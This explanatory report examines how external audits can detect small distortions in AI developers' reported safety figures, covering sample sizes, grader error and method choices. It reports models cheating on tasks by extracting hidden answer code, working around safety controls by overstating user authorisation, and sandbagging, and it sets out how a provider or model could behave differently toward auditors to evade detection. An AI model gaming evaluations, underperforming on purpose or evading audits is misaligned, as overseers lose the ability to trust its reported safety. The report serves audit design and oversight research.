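# How well external audits detect small systematic distortion in reported AI safety metrics

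## What counts as a small systematic distortion, and what can an outside auditor check?

AI companies test their models for dangerous skills and unsafe behaviour before release, and they tend to run the tests themselves. They publish many of the results as numbers, usually in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, includes results from outside testers, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house.

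A developer can shift a reported safety number by a point or two, by accident or on purpose. In an external audit, a body outside the developer checks that number. Whether the audit catches so small a shift depends mostly on how many tests the auditor can run or inspect, and on what the auditor has to compare the number with.

### Three safety metrics and the direction of gaming

A safety metric is a number that summarizes how a model behaved in a safety test. The reported figure is the value a developer publishes or submits for that metric. Gaming means deliberately distorting the figure to make it look better, which can mean raising or lowering it, depending on the metric.

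The attack success rate is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attempt counts as successful when a grader judges it so. The grader can be a person, a program or an AI model. Some attempts are jailbreaks, prompts worded to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Others are prompt injections, instructions hidden in a web page or an email that the model reads while it works. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic puts the chance that a prompt injection gets through within 15 attempts at 2.0%, against 2.6% for its Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. A developer gaming this metric would push it down, and a reduction of one percentage point would be larger than the 0.6-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI reports its prompt-injection result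 for GPT-5.5 as a robustness score where higher is better, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, so gaming would push that figure up.

The share of deceptive responses is the fraction of answers in which a model misleads the person it is dealing with, for instance by asserting a claim that it treats as false elsewhere. A lower share looks better, so gaming would again bias the figure downward. Developers often describe deception in words rather than giving a rate. Anthropic, for example, describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It does give a rate for a related behaviour, reporting that the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Any reported rate of deception depends heavily on how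 the grader defines it.

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. For example, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports a test of Claude Haiku 5.5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Working from known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, the model ran code of its own choosing in 4 of 410 runs. One more or one fewer success would change that rate of about 1% by about a quarter of a percentage point. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains that developers use such scores to decide when extra safety measures come into force. This gives developers a reason to prefer low scores, though a company that sells a model for security work may want the same score to look high.

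An incentive to distort results doesn't show that anyone did so, and developers do publish unflattering results. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared when tested as an agent.

### Noise, method and distortion

All these figures come from a limited number of tests, so a second run of the same test would give a slightly different answer. This variation is called sampling noise. If 3.0% of attacks on a model succeed in the long run, 2,000 attempts should produce about 60 successes, but in 19 runs out of 20 the count will fall between about 45 and 75, or 2.25% to 3.75%. With 20,000 attempts, the range narrows to roughly 2.8% to 3.2%.

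These ranges assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. In one coding test of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave an attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 in 8,000. The successes fell in only 13 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if they had been spread at random. Clustering like this makes a success rate noisier than it would be with the same number of independent attempts.

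Distortion is a shift of the reported figure in one direction, away from what the stated method would give, whether or not anyone intended it. Running more tests does not reduce it. If a third of the successes go missing, the figure settles at 2.0% instead of 3.0% whether there are 2,000 attempts or 20,000, and the larger test only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of measurement theory. They class sampling variation as a reliability problem and systematic mismeasurement as a validity problem, and argue that statistical tests for reliability do not address validity.

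Honest testers can also get different results because they use different prompts, software, graders or definitions. Such a gap, called a method difference, can be much larger than a distortion of a point or two. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three models. A grader that looked only for stock phrases of refusal counted 144 successful jailbreaks in 150 cases, or 96.0%. An AI grader that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 4, or 2.7%. Many of the responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help. Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement alone does not show which grader is wrong.

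The harness, meaning the software around a model during a test, including its tools, prompts and limits, also causes differences in scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that improvements of 2 to 3 percentage points, which are common in comparisons of coding systems, are within the variation of a single run.

Nobody can therefore call a figure distorted without knowing the method behind it. A developer that grades responses by looking for refusal phrases, and says so, has published a poor measure of safety but has not distorted the figure in the sense used here. The auditor checks only whether the stated method produced the reported number.

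### A reported 2.0% that should have been 3.0%

Suppose a developer makes 2,000 attack attempts on its model. The developer's stated method would count 60 successes if applied faithfully, an attack success rate of 3.0%, but the developer reports 40, or 2.0%. The reported figure leaves out a third of the successful attacks, yet the rate differs by only one percentage point, which looks small beside the rates of 16.5% and 20.0% that Anthropic measured for two rivals' models on its 15-attempt test.

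The developer could have arrived at 2.0%, or protected it from discovery, by four routes:

- False entries: someone alters the stored results so that 20 successful attacks stand in the records as failures.
- A favourable choice of method or run: the developer tries several graders, settings or repeat runs and publishes the lowest result as if there had been no others.
- Different behaviour towards the auditor: the developer recognises the auditor's queries and has the model answer them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users, so that the audit seems to confirm 2.0%.
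- A smaller or selected sample: the developer makes 2,500 attempts with 75 successes, leaves out 500 attempts that went badly, and reports the other 2,000.

Only false entries require someone to record something untrue about a single test. Choosing among runs is common in much of AI research, and its effect is about the size of the distortions considered here. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured this effect for AI agents that build prediction models, on a quality scale where a typical single attempt scored 0.74. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. Choosing settings can distort results in a similar way. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that attack success rates vary substantially with the attack's settings, so the rate from one chosen configuration is a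 poor guide to the typical rate.

### What an auditor can do

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" to mean a broad examination of a company's systems and practices with access to non-public information. An audit includes what they call verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. Checking one reported figure is verification, and an auditor can do it in four ways.

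The most direct check is a re-run, in which the auditor repeats the test on the model. The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's records, but does need the same prompts, grader and harness, because otherwise differences in method will hide a small distortion. Published reports seldom include these. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected public results and found that nearly all lacked the information needed to repeat the test. The gap was widest in results that developers reported on their own models. The model may also behave differently when the auditor tests it.

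In a record check, the auditor rescores a sample of the developer's stored test records. In the running example, 20 false entries would be among the 1,960 recorded as failures, so a random sample of 100 of those would contain about one false entry. The difference in method largely disappears because the auditor scores the same responses that the developer graded. The check cannot reveal runs that the developer left out of the records.

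The auditor can also compare the figure with a baseline, which is the value the auditor expects based on private data, a statistical model or earlier results. If the previous version of the model scored 3.1% and its defences haven't changed, a score of 2.0% needs explaining. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a platform that alters its answers to the auditor but not to its users can always escape detection if it knows the auditor's baseline, because it can choose answers that satisfy both the baseline and the rule. A related device is the canary, an audit query whose true answer the auditor already knows, placed among the others to reveal altered answers. In the running example, it might be an attack that the auditor has seen succeed against the public version of the model. If the model repeatedly refuses it during the audit,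 something differs between the audited and public versions.

Finally, an auditor with no access can study a series of published figures. If the true rate were 2.0% and each release were tested with 2,000 attempts, chance alone would typically shift the result by about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. Five reports in a row of exactly 2.0% would therefore give the auditor reason to question the figures.

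### How often an audit is right

An auditor checking a noisy figure can wrongly accuse an honest developer or clear a distorted figure. Suppose the auditor re-runs the 2,000 attempts, having decided beforehand to flag the reported 2.0% if 51 or more succeed. If the model's long-run rate really is 2.0%, chance alone will produce 51 or more successes in about 5 audits out of 100. This probability of flagging an undistorted figure is the false alarm rate. If the long-run rate is 3.0%, about 89 audits in 100 will reach 51. This probability of flagging a distortion of a given size is the audit's power. Raising the threshold to 56 reduces false alarms to about 1 in 100, but also reduces power to about 72 in 100.

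The minimum detectable distortion is the smallest shift that an audit flags with a stated power at a stated false alarm rate, here 80% and 5%. With the threshold at 51, it is slightly over 0.8 percentage points, so the distortion in the running example is just large enough to detect.

That result overstates what the auditor can detect, because it treats the developer's 2.0% as exact. The developer's figure comes from 2,000 attempts, so it has sampling error too. Once the auditor allows for that error, the same re-run catches the one-point distortion only about two times in three, and the minimum detectable distortion rises to about 1.25 points. An audit as large as the original test is therefore too small to detect a one-point distortion reliably, and a clean result from it is weak evidence that the reported figure is right. The size the audit needs to be can be calculated.

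### Discrepancy and intent

These checks can show that the developer's figure and the auditor's differ by more than chance readily explains. They don't establish why, although the pattern of errors offers some clues. Suppose a record check finds 20 successes marked as failures and no errors in the other direction. Random errors would mostly turn failures into successes, because there are 1,940 failures and only 60 successes. If a clerk mislabelled one record in a hundred at random, about 19 failures would become successes and hardly any successes would become failures, raising the reported rate from 3% to nearly 4%. Lowering it to 2.0% requires errors that favour one direction. However, a grader that overlooks subtle harm would also produce such errors, and a developer could have chosen it in good faith.

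The distortion may even come from the model itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes sandbagging as underperformance in a test that makes a model look less capable or dangerous than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* lists several ways this could arise, including bad actors training a model to do it and a developer causing it by mistake, for instance through a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous skill. An auditor who sees only the scores would find the same shortfall in both cases.

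Past audits of online platforms have left the same ambiguity. Researchers found errors in data that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had given to scientists, and Facebook's recommendation algorithm changed during another study. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention both episodes when warning about manipulation, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists them among the practical difficulties of auditing, but neither account establishes that anyone meant to mislead.

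To show intent, an auditor needs other evidence, such as an edit history that shows who changed the 20 entries and when, a log of runs that the developer never published, or messages in which staff discuss the number they want. Brundage and colleagues account for this in their four assurance levels, the higher of which aim to rule out deception as well as error, and they call for access to governance records and staff interviews. They judge the top two levels to be out of reach for now. A regulator can have a wrong figure corrected without that level of assurance, since 2.0% understates the risk by a third whatever the reason, but accusing the developer of gaming the metric requires more evidence than the gap between the reported and correct figures.

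## How many tests must an auditor run to notice a shift of a given size?

In the running example, a developer reports an attack success rate of 2.0% when its stated method would give 3.0%. An auditor who repeats the test with a number of attempts fixed beforehand needs about 1,400 to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the shift, if it treats the 2.0% as exact. If it allows for the noise in the developer's own test, the developer and the auditor each need about 3,000 attempts. These numbers can be several times larger when test items are related, though reusing the developer's own items avoids most of that increase.

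### The reported figure as a fixed claim

Suppose the auditor treats 2.0% as the exact rate the model must meet and makes n fresh attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the measured rate varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.14/√n at a rate of 2.0% and 0.171/√n at 3.0%.

The auditor flags the figure if the measured rate comes out above some threshold. An honest figure should trigger a flag in only 5% of audits. Measurements that follow a normal curve land more than 1.645 standard errors above their average 5% of the time, so the threshold has to lie 1.645 standard errors above 2.0%. A distorted figure should trigger a flag in 80% of audits. Measurements land more than 0.842 standard errors below their average 20% of the time, so the threshold also has to lie 0.842 standard errors below 3.0%. The smallest adequate n is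 the one at which both conditions give the same threshold:

0.02 + 1.645 × 0.14/√n = 0.03 − 0.842 × 0.171/√n

Solving for √n gives (0.230 + 0.144)/0.01, or 37.4, so n is about 1,400. The threshold is then 2.62%, so the auditor flags the figure if there are 37 or more successes.

For any reported rate p₀ and true rate p₁ that lie a distance d apart, the same steps give

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / d]²

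The formula is much older than AI testing. *Sample sizes required*, a page in NIST's engineering handbook, derives it for factory defects. In its example, a manager who wants a 90% chance of noticing that a defect rate has risen from 10% to 20% has to inspect 102 items. The page also adds 1/d to the total to correct for using a smooth normal curve to approximate whole-number counts, which raises the auditor's 1,400 attempts to 1,500.

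Halving the distortion d roughly quadruples the required sample, because noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts. Detecting a half-point shift, from 2.5% to a reported 2.0%, takes about 5,200 attempts, and a quarter-point shift takes about 20,200. The increase from a one-point to a half-point shift is slightly less than fourfold because a rate of 2.5% is slightly less variable than one of 3.0%. Using stricter error rates increases the sample less than halving the shift does. With 1% false alarms and 90% power, the one-point shift takes about 3,000 attempts.

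### Allowing for the developer's noise

Treating the claimed rate as fixed makes sense when the developer has promised it or a regulator has set it as a limit, but a published test result has sampling noise of its own. If an honest developer and an auditor each make 2,000 attempts, and the auditor treats the developer's figure as exact, the false alarm rate is about 12% instead of 5%.

To correct for this, the auditor adds the two variances. With n attempts on each side, the standard error of the difference is √((p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))/n). In the running example the two terms are 0.0196 and 0.0291, and together they come to 0.0487. The one-point gap has to be as large as 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, so

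n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.0487 / 0.01² ≈ 3,000

The doubling compared with the fixed claim comes almost entirely from the developer's side of the comparison. If the auditor and developer each run only 2,000 attempts, the standard error is 0.49 points and the threshold is a gap of 0.81 points. A true gap of one point is 0.38 standard errors above that threshold, so the auditor catches it about 65% of the time.

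An auditor can't fully make up for a small original test by running a larger one of its own. If the developer made 2,000 attempts and will make no more, the auditor needs roughly 7,000 to reach 80% power. Even with unlimited attempts, the smallest shift the auditor could reliably detect would be about 0.9 points, because its attempts don't reduce the noise in the developer's figure.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of calculation to language-model testing when most published scores had no error bars. In one example, Miller compares two models on the same questions and calculates that detecting a three-point difference with 80% power and a two-sided 5% false alarm rate takes 969 questions, under assumptions Miller describes as fictional but reasonable.

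Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the method to safety tests, where rates are much lower. A one-sided test needs 3,679 prompts per model to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. These rates are assumptions, not measurements of any model. Kaur calculated that, at these rates, the power of eight public test sets ranges from 15% for a set of 250 prompts to 59% for one of 2,100. The widely cited AdvBench, with 520 prompts, reaches 23%. None of the eight sets is large enough to reliably detect a halving of the harm rate, which is a larger relative distortion than the one in the running example.

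### Higher and lower rates

The variance p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, where it is 0.25, about 13 times its value at 2%. Many capability scores and some attack success rates are near 50%. The table uses 80% power and a one-sided 5% false alarm rate.

| Reported and true rate | Shift in points | Attempts against a fixed claim | Attempts on each side, two equal samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.3% | 0.1 | 14,300 | 30,800 |
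| 2.0% and 2.5% | 0.5 | 5,200 | 10,900 |
| 2.0% and 3.0% | 1 | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| 2.0% and 4.0% | 2 | 390 | 900 |
| 50% and 51% | 1 | 15,500 | 30,900 |
| 50% and 52% | 2 | 3,900 | 7,700 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 | 620 | 1,230 |

Detecting a one-point shift takes eleven times as many attempts when the attack success rate is near 50% as when it is near 2%. The shift also matters less near 50%, where it changes the figure by a fiftieth rather than a third. If the developer instead leaves out a third of the successes, detection takes ten times as many attempts at a rate of 0.3% as at 3.0%. The same proportional distortion therefore becomes harder to detect as models become harder to attack.

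### Related test items

All of these numbers hold only if the attempts are independent. When testers make many attempts at one scenario, or write many prompts from one template, each further attempt adds less information than an independent one would.

The usual measure of this overlap is the intraclass correlation, written r here. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. At r = 0, two attempts at one scenario are no more alike than any other two. At r = 1, every attempt at a given scenario ends the same way. If a single attempt has variance v, the total of m attempts at one scenario has variance mv plus a further m(m − 1)rv, because each of the m attempts is correlated with the m − 1 others. Dividing by mv, the variance that independent attempts would have had, gives the design effect:

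1 + (m − 1)r

With 10 attempts per scenario and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Testing the fixed claim then takes about 5,200 attempts instead of 1,400, and comparing two samples takes about 11,100 attempts per sample instead of 3,000. At this design effect, 2,000 attempts spread over 200 scenarios carry as much information as 540 independent ones. An auditor who makes 2,000 attempts at 200 new scenarios of the same kind catches the one-point distortion only 28% of the time, and the minimum detectable distortion rises from about 1.25 points to 2.7.

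The intraclass correlation may be higher than 0.3, in which case the auditor would need more tests. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave AI agents the same questions up to 64 times each and measured how consistently they succeeded. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools and several steps of reasoning, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on a set of research questions. Those tests measured ability, so the values may not apply to tests of resistance to attack.

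Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the design effect predicts real noise. One experiment used school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the details. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were 10 versions each of 10 templates. The intraclass correlation, estimated from separate questions, was 0.74, compared with about 0.04 in a second experiment on software tasks grouped by code repository.

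The simple formula correctly predicted an increase in the mathematics experiment but underestimated it by 13 to 21%. Qiu traces the error to the limited supply of templates. The 100-template samples used up much of the pool and so varied less than the formula assumes, which made the concentrated samples look worse by comparison. When Qiu accounted for the actual sampling plan, the prediction came within a few percent of the observed increase. An auditor working from a small, fixed set of attack scenarios would need the same correction.

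With a fixed number of runs, an auditor gets a more precise estimate by using more scenarios and fewer attempts at each. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as inconsistency on a single task, and spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%. Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5 concentrates its runs, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Even if r were as low as 0.05, the design effect would be about 11, and the 8,000 attempts would give only as much information as about 730 independent ones.

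Auditors often can't work out the design effect from what developers publish. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found none that reported how strongly the results within a group were related. The model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, reports 4 flagged cases among 328 prompts, for example, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a bad response, but not the share of responses that were bad, which is more relevant to users.

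Estimating r from the audit itself works badly when there are few groups. Qiu tried resampling whole repositories, a standard remedy for related items, but with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 53% of the time. Estimating r from earlier results works better. The published results of 10 randomly chosen systems predicted the typical noise for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

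### Repeating the developer's own items

The design effect of 3.7 applies to an auditor who draws new scenarios. If the auditor instead repeats the developer's 200 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each, a badly defended scenario raises both results, so its effect cancels when the two are compared. This leaves only the variation within scenarios, which is 1 − r, or 70%, of the total. The auditor then needs about 2,100 attempts instead of the 11,100 needed with new scenarios, and repeating the original 2,000 attempts detects the one-point distortion 78% of the time.

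*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise in a score into data noise, which comes from having drawn one set of questions and not another, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Testing the same model twice on the same questions leaves only prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when comparing pairs of models, so testers should average over several answers to each question as well as use the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing two models' results question by question lowered the smallest significant difference between them from 11 points to 8, and averaging as well lowered it to between 2 and 4. An auditor gets only part of the gain from averaging, because it can average its own answers but can't add to the developer's.

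If the developer also shares its result for each item, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing two agents. The test ignores items where the two results agree. It counts the disagreements in each direction, a and b, and computes (|a − b| − 1)²/(a + b). Values above about 2.7 are significant in a one-sided 5% test.

Suppose the developer and the auditor each try the same 2,000 attacks once, and the model always responds to a given attack in the same way. The auditor finds 20 successful attacks that were recorded as failures, and no failed attacks that were recorded as successes. The test value is 19²/20, or 18, which leaves no real doubt that there is a shift. If the model's responses instead varied so much that the auditor's and developer's successes hardly overlapped, about 59 attacks would succeed only for the auditor and about 39 only for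 the developer. The same gap of 20 would then give a value of 3.7, and chance alone would often push it below the threshold.

Miller advises against making the model more predictable by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its answers. A lower temperature can change the average score as well as the noise, so the auditor would be measuring a different rate from the one the developer reported.

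Repeating the same items cannot show whether the developer selected them to get a favorable result. If the developer reached 2.0% by choosing scenarios in which attacks tend to fail, an auditor who repeats the test faithfully will also get 2.0%. An auditor who suspects selection has to draw new scenarios, which requires a larger sample.

Before comparing its results with the developer's figure, an auditor can run its own test twice on the same model and see how often its procedure reports a difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, comparing two samples from the same model, so there is no true effect to find. This lets the auditor measure the false alarm rate instead of calculating it from a formula whose assumptions may not hold.

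### Rates near zero

The normal approximation works poorly for small counts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% confidence intervals based on the approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger in smaller evaluations. If a model passes every question or fails every question, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain.

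The test of Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned earlier, in which the model broke into a browser component in 4 of 410 runs, is small enough for the choice of interval to matter. The normal approximation puts the true rate between 0.02% and 1.9%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, gives 0.4% to 2.5%. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely, and it gives nearly the same range. The normal interval is too low at both ends, so an auditor using it would wrongly rule out a true rate of 2.2%, which could plausibly have produced this result.

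For the audit itself, the auditor sets the threshold with an exact calculation instead of the normal approximation. If the developer claims a 1% rate and the auditor repeats the 410 runs, the auditor should expect about four successes. Flagging the figure at eight would give almost 6% false alarms, which is over the limit, so the threshold has to be nine, which gives between 2% and 3%. The auditor then catches the distortion 80% of the time only if the true rate is at least about 2.8%, nearly three times the claim.

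A report of no successes is consistent with a true rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Kaur applies this "rule of three" to the public test sets. Zero harmful responses to 520 prompts is consistent with rates up to 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 with rates up to 0.14%. A developer could report zero when its method would have found a few successes, and an audit of the same size might well find zero too.

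Samples that are both small and related are harder still. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. In a NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also favour explicit models, which estimate how hard each item is and how much of the variance comes from each source. The drawback is that the auditor and the developer have to agree on the model before they can agree on the result.

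### What a flag or a pass is worth

Power is the chance that an audit flags a distorted figure, and the false alarm rate is the chance that it flags an accurate one. To work out how likely it is that a flagged or passed figure is distorted, an auditor also needs to know how common distortion is, and nobody knows that for AI safety figures.

Suppose 10% of figures are distorted by one point, and an auditor checks 1,000 of them using a test with 65% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The auditor flags 65 of the 100 distorted figures and 45 of the 900 undistorted ones, so 59% of the 110 flags are correct. The other 890 figures pass, and 35 of them (about 4%) are distorted.

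Kaur explains the same reasoning using odds. Before the audit, the odds that a figure is distorted are 1 to 9. A flag is 13 times as likely for a distorted figure as for an honest one (65% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 13 to 9. A pass is 0.37 times as likely (35% against 95%), so it lowers them to about 1 to 24. These multipliers stay the same whatever the starting odds. If only 1% of figures were distorted, about 12% of flags would be right. If half were distorted, 93% of flags would be right, but 27% of the figures that passed would also be distorted.

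The auditor can make flags more reliable by raising the threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate, 81% of flags would be right, but power would fall to 38% and more than 6% of passed figures would be distorted. The higher threshold suits an auditor who publishes its flags as findings. If a flag only leads to a closer look at the developer's records, the lower threshold's 45 false alarms in 900 are more acceptable than the higher threshold's 62 missed distortions in 100.

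A pass from a weak audit is only slight evidence that a figure is undistorted. The auditor who used 200 new scenarios had 28% power, and nearly 8% of the figures it passed would be distorted, compared with 10% before the audit. When the possible rates are very low, even a test with no harmful responses can provide little evidence. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without a harmful response cut the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 14. The same result multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77.

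An auditor's flags lose value fastest when it underestimates the noise in its own measurements. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications, one of them a safety benchmark, largely because they left out variation from the choice of AI grader. Adding test items doesn't reduce that variation. With a standard error 53% too small, a nominal 5% false alarm rate is really about 22%. If 100 of 1,000 figures were distorted and the auditor caught all of them, it would also flag 198 honest ones, and only about a third of its flags would be right.

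## How far can choices of method move a safety figure without any false entry?

Two honest testers can report attack success rates of 3.7% and 2.7% for the same model if one tester's grader mistakes 1 failed attack in 100 for a success. That gap is about as large as the distortion in the running example, and larger tests don't close it. Changing the harness has moved some capability scores by more than 30 points. Publishing the best of several runs moves an attack success rate less, usually by under a point, but an auditor who repeats the test will rarely detect this.

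### The detection floor

Suppose honest measurements of one model can differ by up to b points because testers use different graders, prompts or harnesses, and the auditor doesn't know in which direction. The gap between the developer's figure and the auditor's is then the sum of any distortion, the method difference and sampling noise. To hold false alarms at 5% even when the honest difference is at its largest, the auditor has to flag only gaps larger than b + 1.645 standard errors. For an 80% chance of being flagged, a distortion then has to be b + 2.487 standard errors if the two methods agree, and 2b + 2.487 standard errors if they differ by the full b points in the direction that offsets part of the distortion.

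With 3,000 attempts on each side, 2.487 standard errors equal about one point. If b is half a point, the minimum detectable distortion is about 1.5 points at best and 2.0 at worst. Unlimited attempts would lower those values only to 0.5 and 1.0. No number of attempts would let the auditor distinguish a distortion smaller than b from a legitimate difference of method.

The auditor can lower b by adopting the developer's method or by measuring how much the two methods differ. Measuring the difference is fairly easy for graders, because both graders can score the same saved responses.

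### Grader error

A grader can miss real successes and can count failed attacks as successes. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it counts, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. On average,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate is 3%, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate produces a measured rate of 0.9 × 3% + 1% × 97%, or 3.67%. With the same sensitivity and no false positives, the measured rate is 2.7%. Both graders would look excellent in a validation study, since they judge 98.7% and 99.7% of responses correctly.

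False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed, for the same reason that the careless clerk's random errors raised the rate earlier. Here, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point adds 0.97 points to the figure, while lowering sensitivity by the same amount subtracts only 0.03 points.

Using one grader throughout doesn't solve the problem, because its error rates can change with the model. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems have the same true rate, 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. It follows that the grader catches 90% of real successes on the first system and 76% on the second, with false positive rates of 30% and 16% respectively. The paper also cites a real case, in which two graders often misjudged a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic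 model, as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the grader's error rates on responses that people have also labelled, correcting the reported rate, and giving an interval that covers the uncertainty in both the test and the labels. When attack success rates are low, the number of labelled responses limits how precise the corrected rate can be. Suppose people label 500 failed attacks and the grader wrongly counts 5 of them as successes. The Wilson interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.4% to 2.3%. An observed rate of 3.67% then corresponds to a true rate anywhere from 1.5% to 3.6%, even if the developer made a million attempts and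 the auditor knew the grader's sensitivity exactly. That range contains both the 2.0% and the 3.0% of the running example. Estimating the false-positive rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 6,000 labelled failures.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that testers need to justify applying error rates measured on one model to another. It also warns that even a modest leftover bias can reverse the apparent order of two nearly tied scores. This warning applies to an auditor looking for a one-point shift, who is always comparing nearly tied scores.

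Real graders can differ by far more than this. Across eight attacks on three small models, Nguyen and colleagues found average success rates of 68.3% with a search for refusal phrases, 20.0% with a trained classifier and 26.8% with an AI grader. The auditor also can't convert one grader's results into another's by subtracting a constant, because the gap between graders varies by attack. For an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, the success rate was 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the AI grader. For the translated requests described earlier, it was 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the AI grader.

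### Attempts, scoring rules and harnesses

"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.2%, that chance is about 3.0% for 15 attempts and about 2.0% for 10, so a developer could produce the whole one-point shift by stopping after 10 attempts instead of 15. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because successes tend to come from the same few requests.

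Researchers have published comparisons of rates measured in such different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. For its own attack, the study counted a request as a success if a response selected from 392 succeeded, but the rival attack got only one response per request. Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number of responses can matter, using 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2, an old Meta model. None succeeded with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request, the AI grader found a success for half of the requests.

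Testers also have to decide how to score unexpected behaviour. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this choice when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

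METR considers none of these estimates robust. Stating the scoring rule would prevent a developer and an auditor from reporting 270 and 11 hours for the same runs, but their figures could still differ if they disagreed about which attempts were cheating. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

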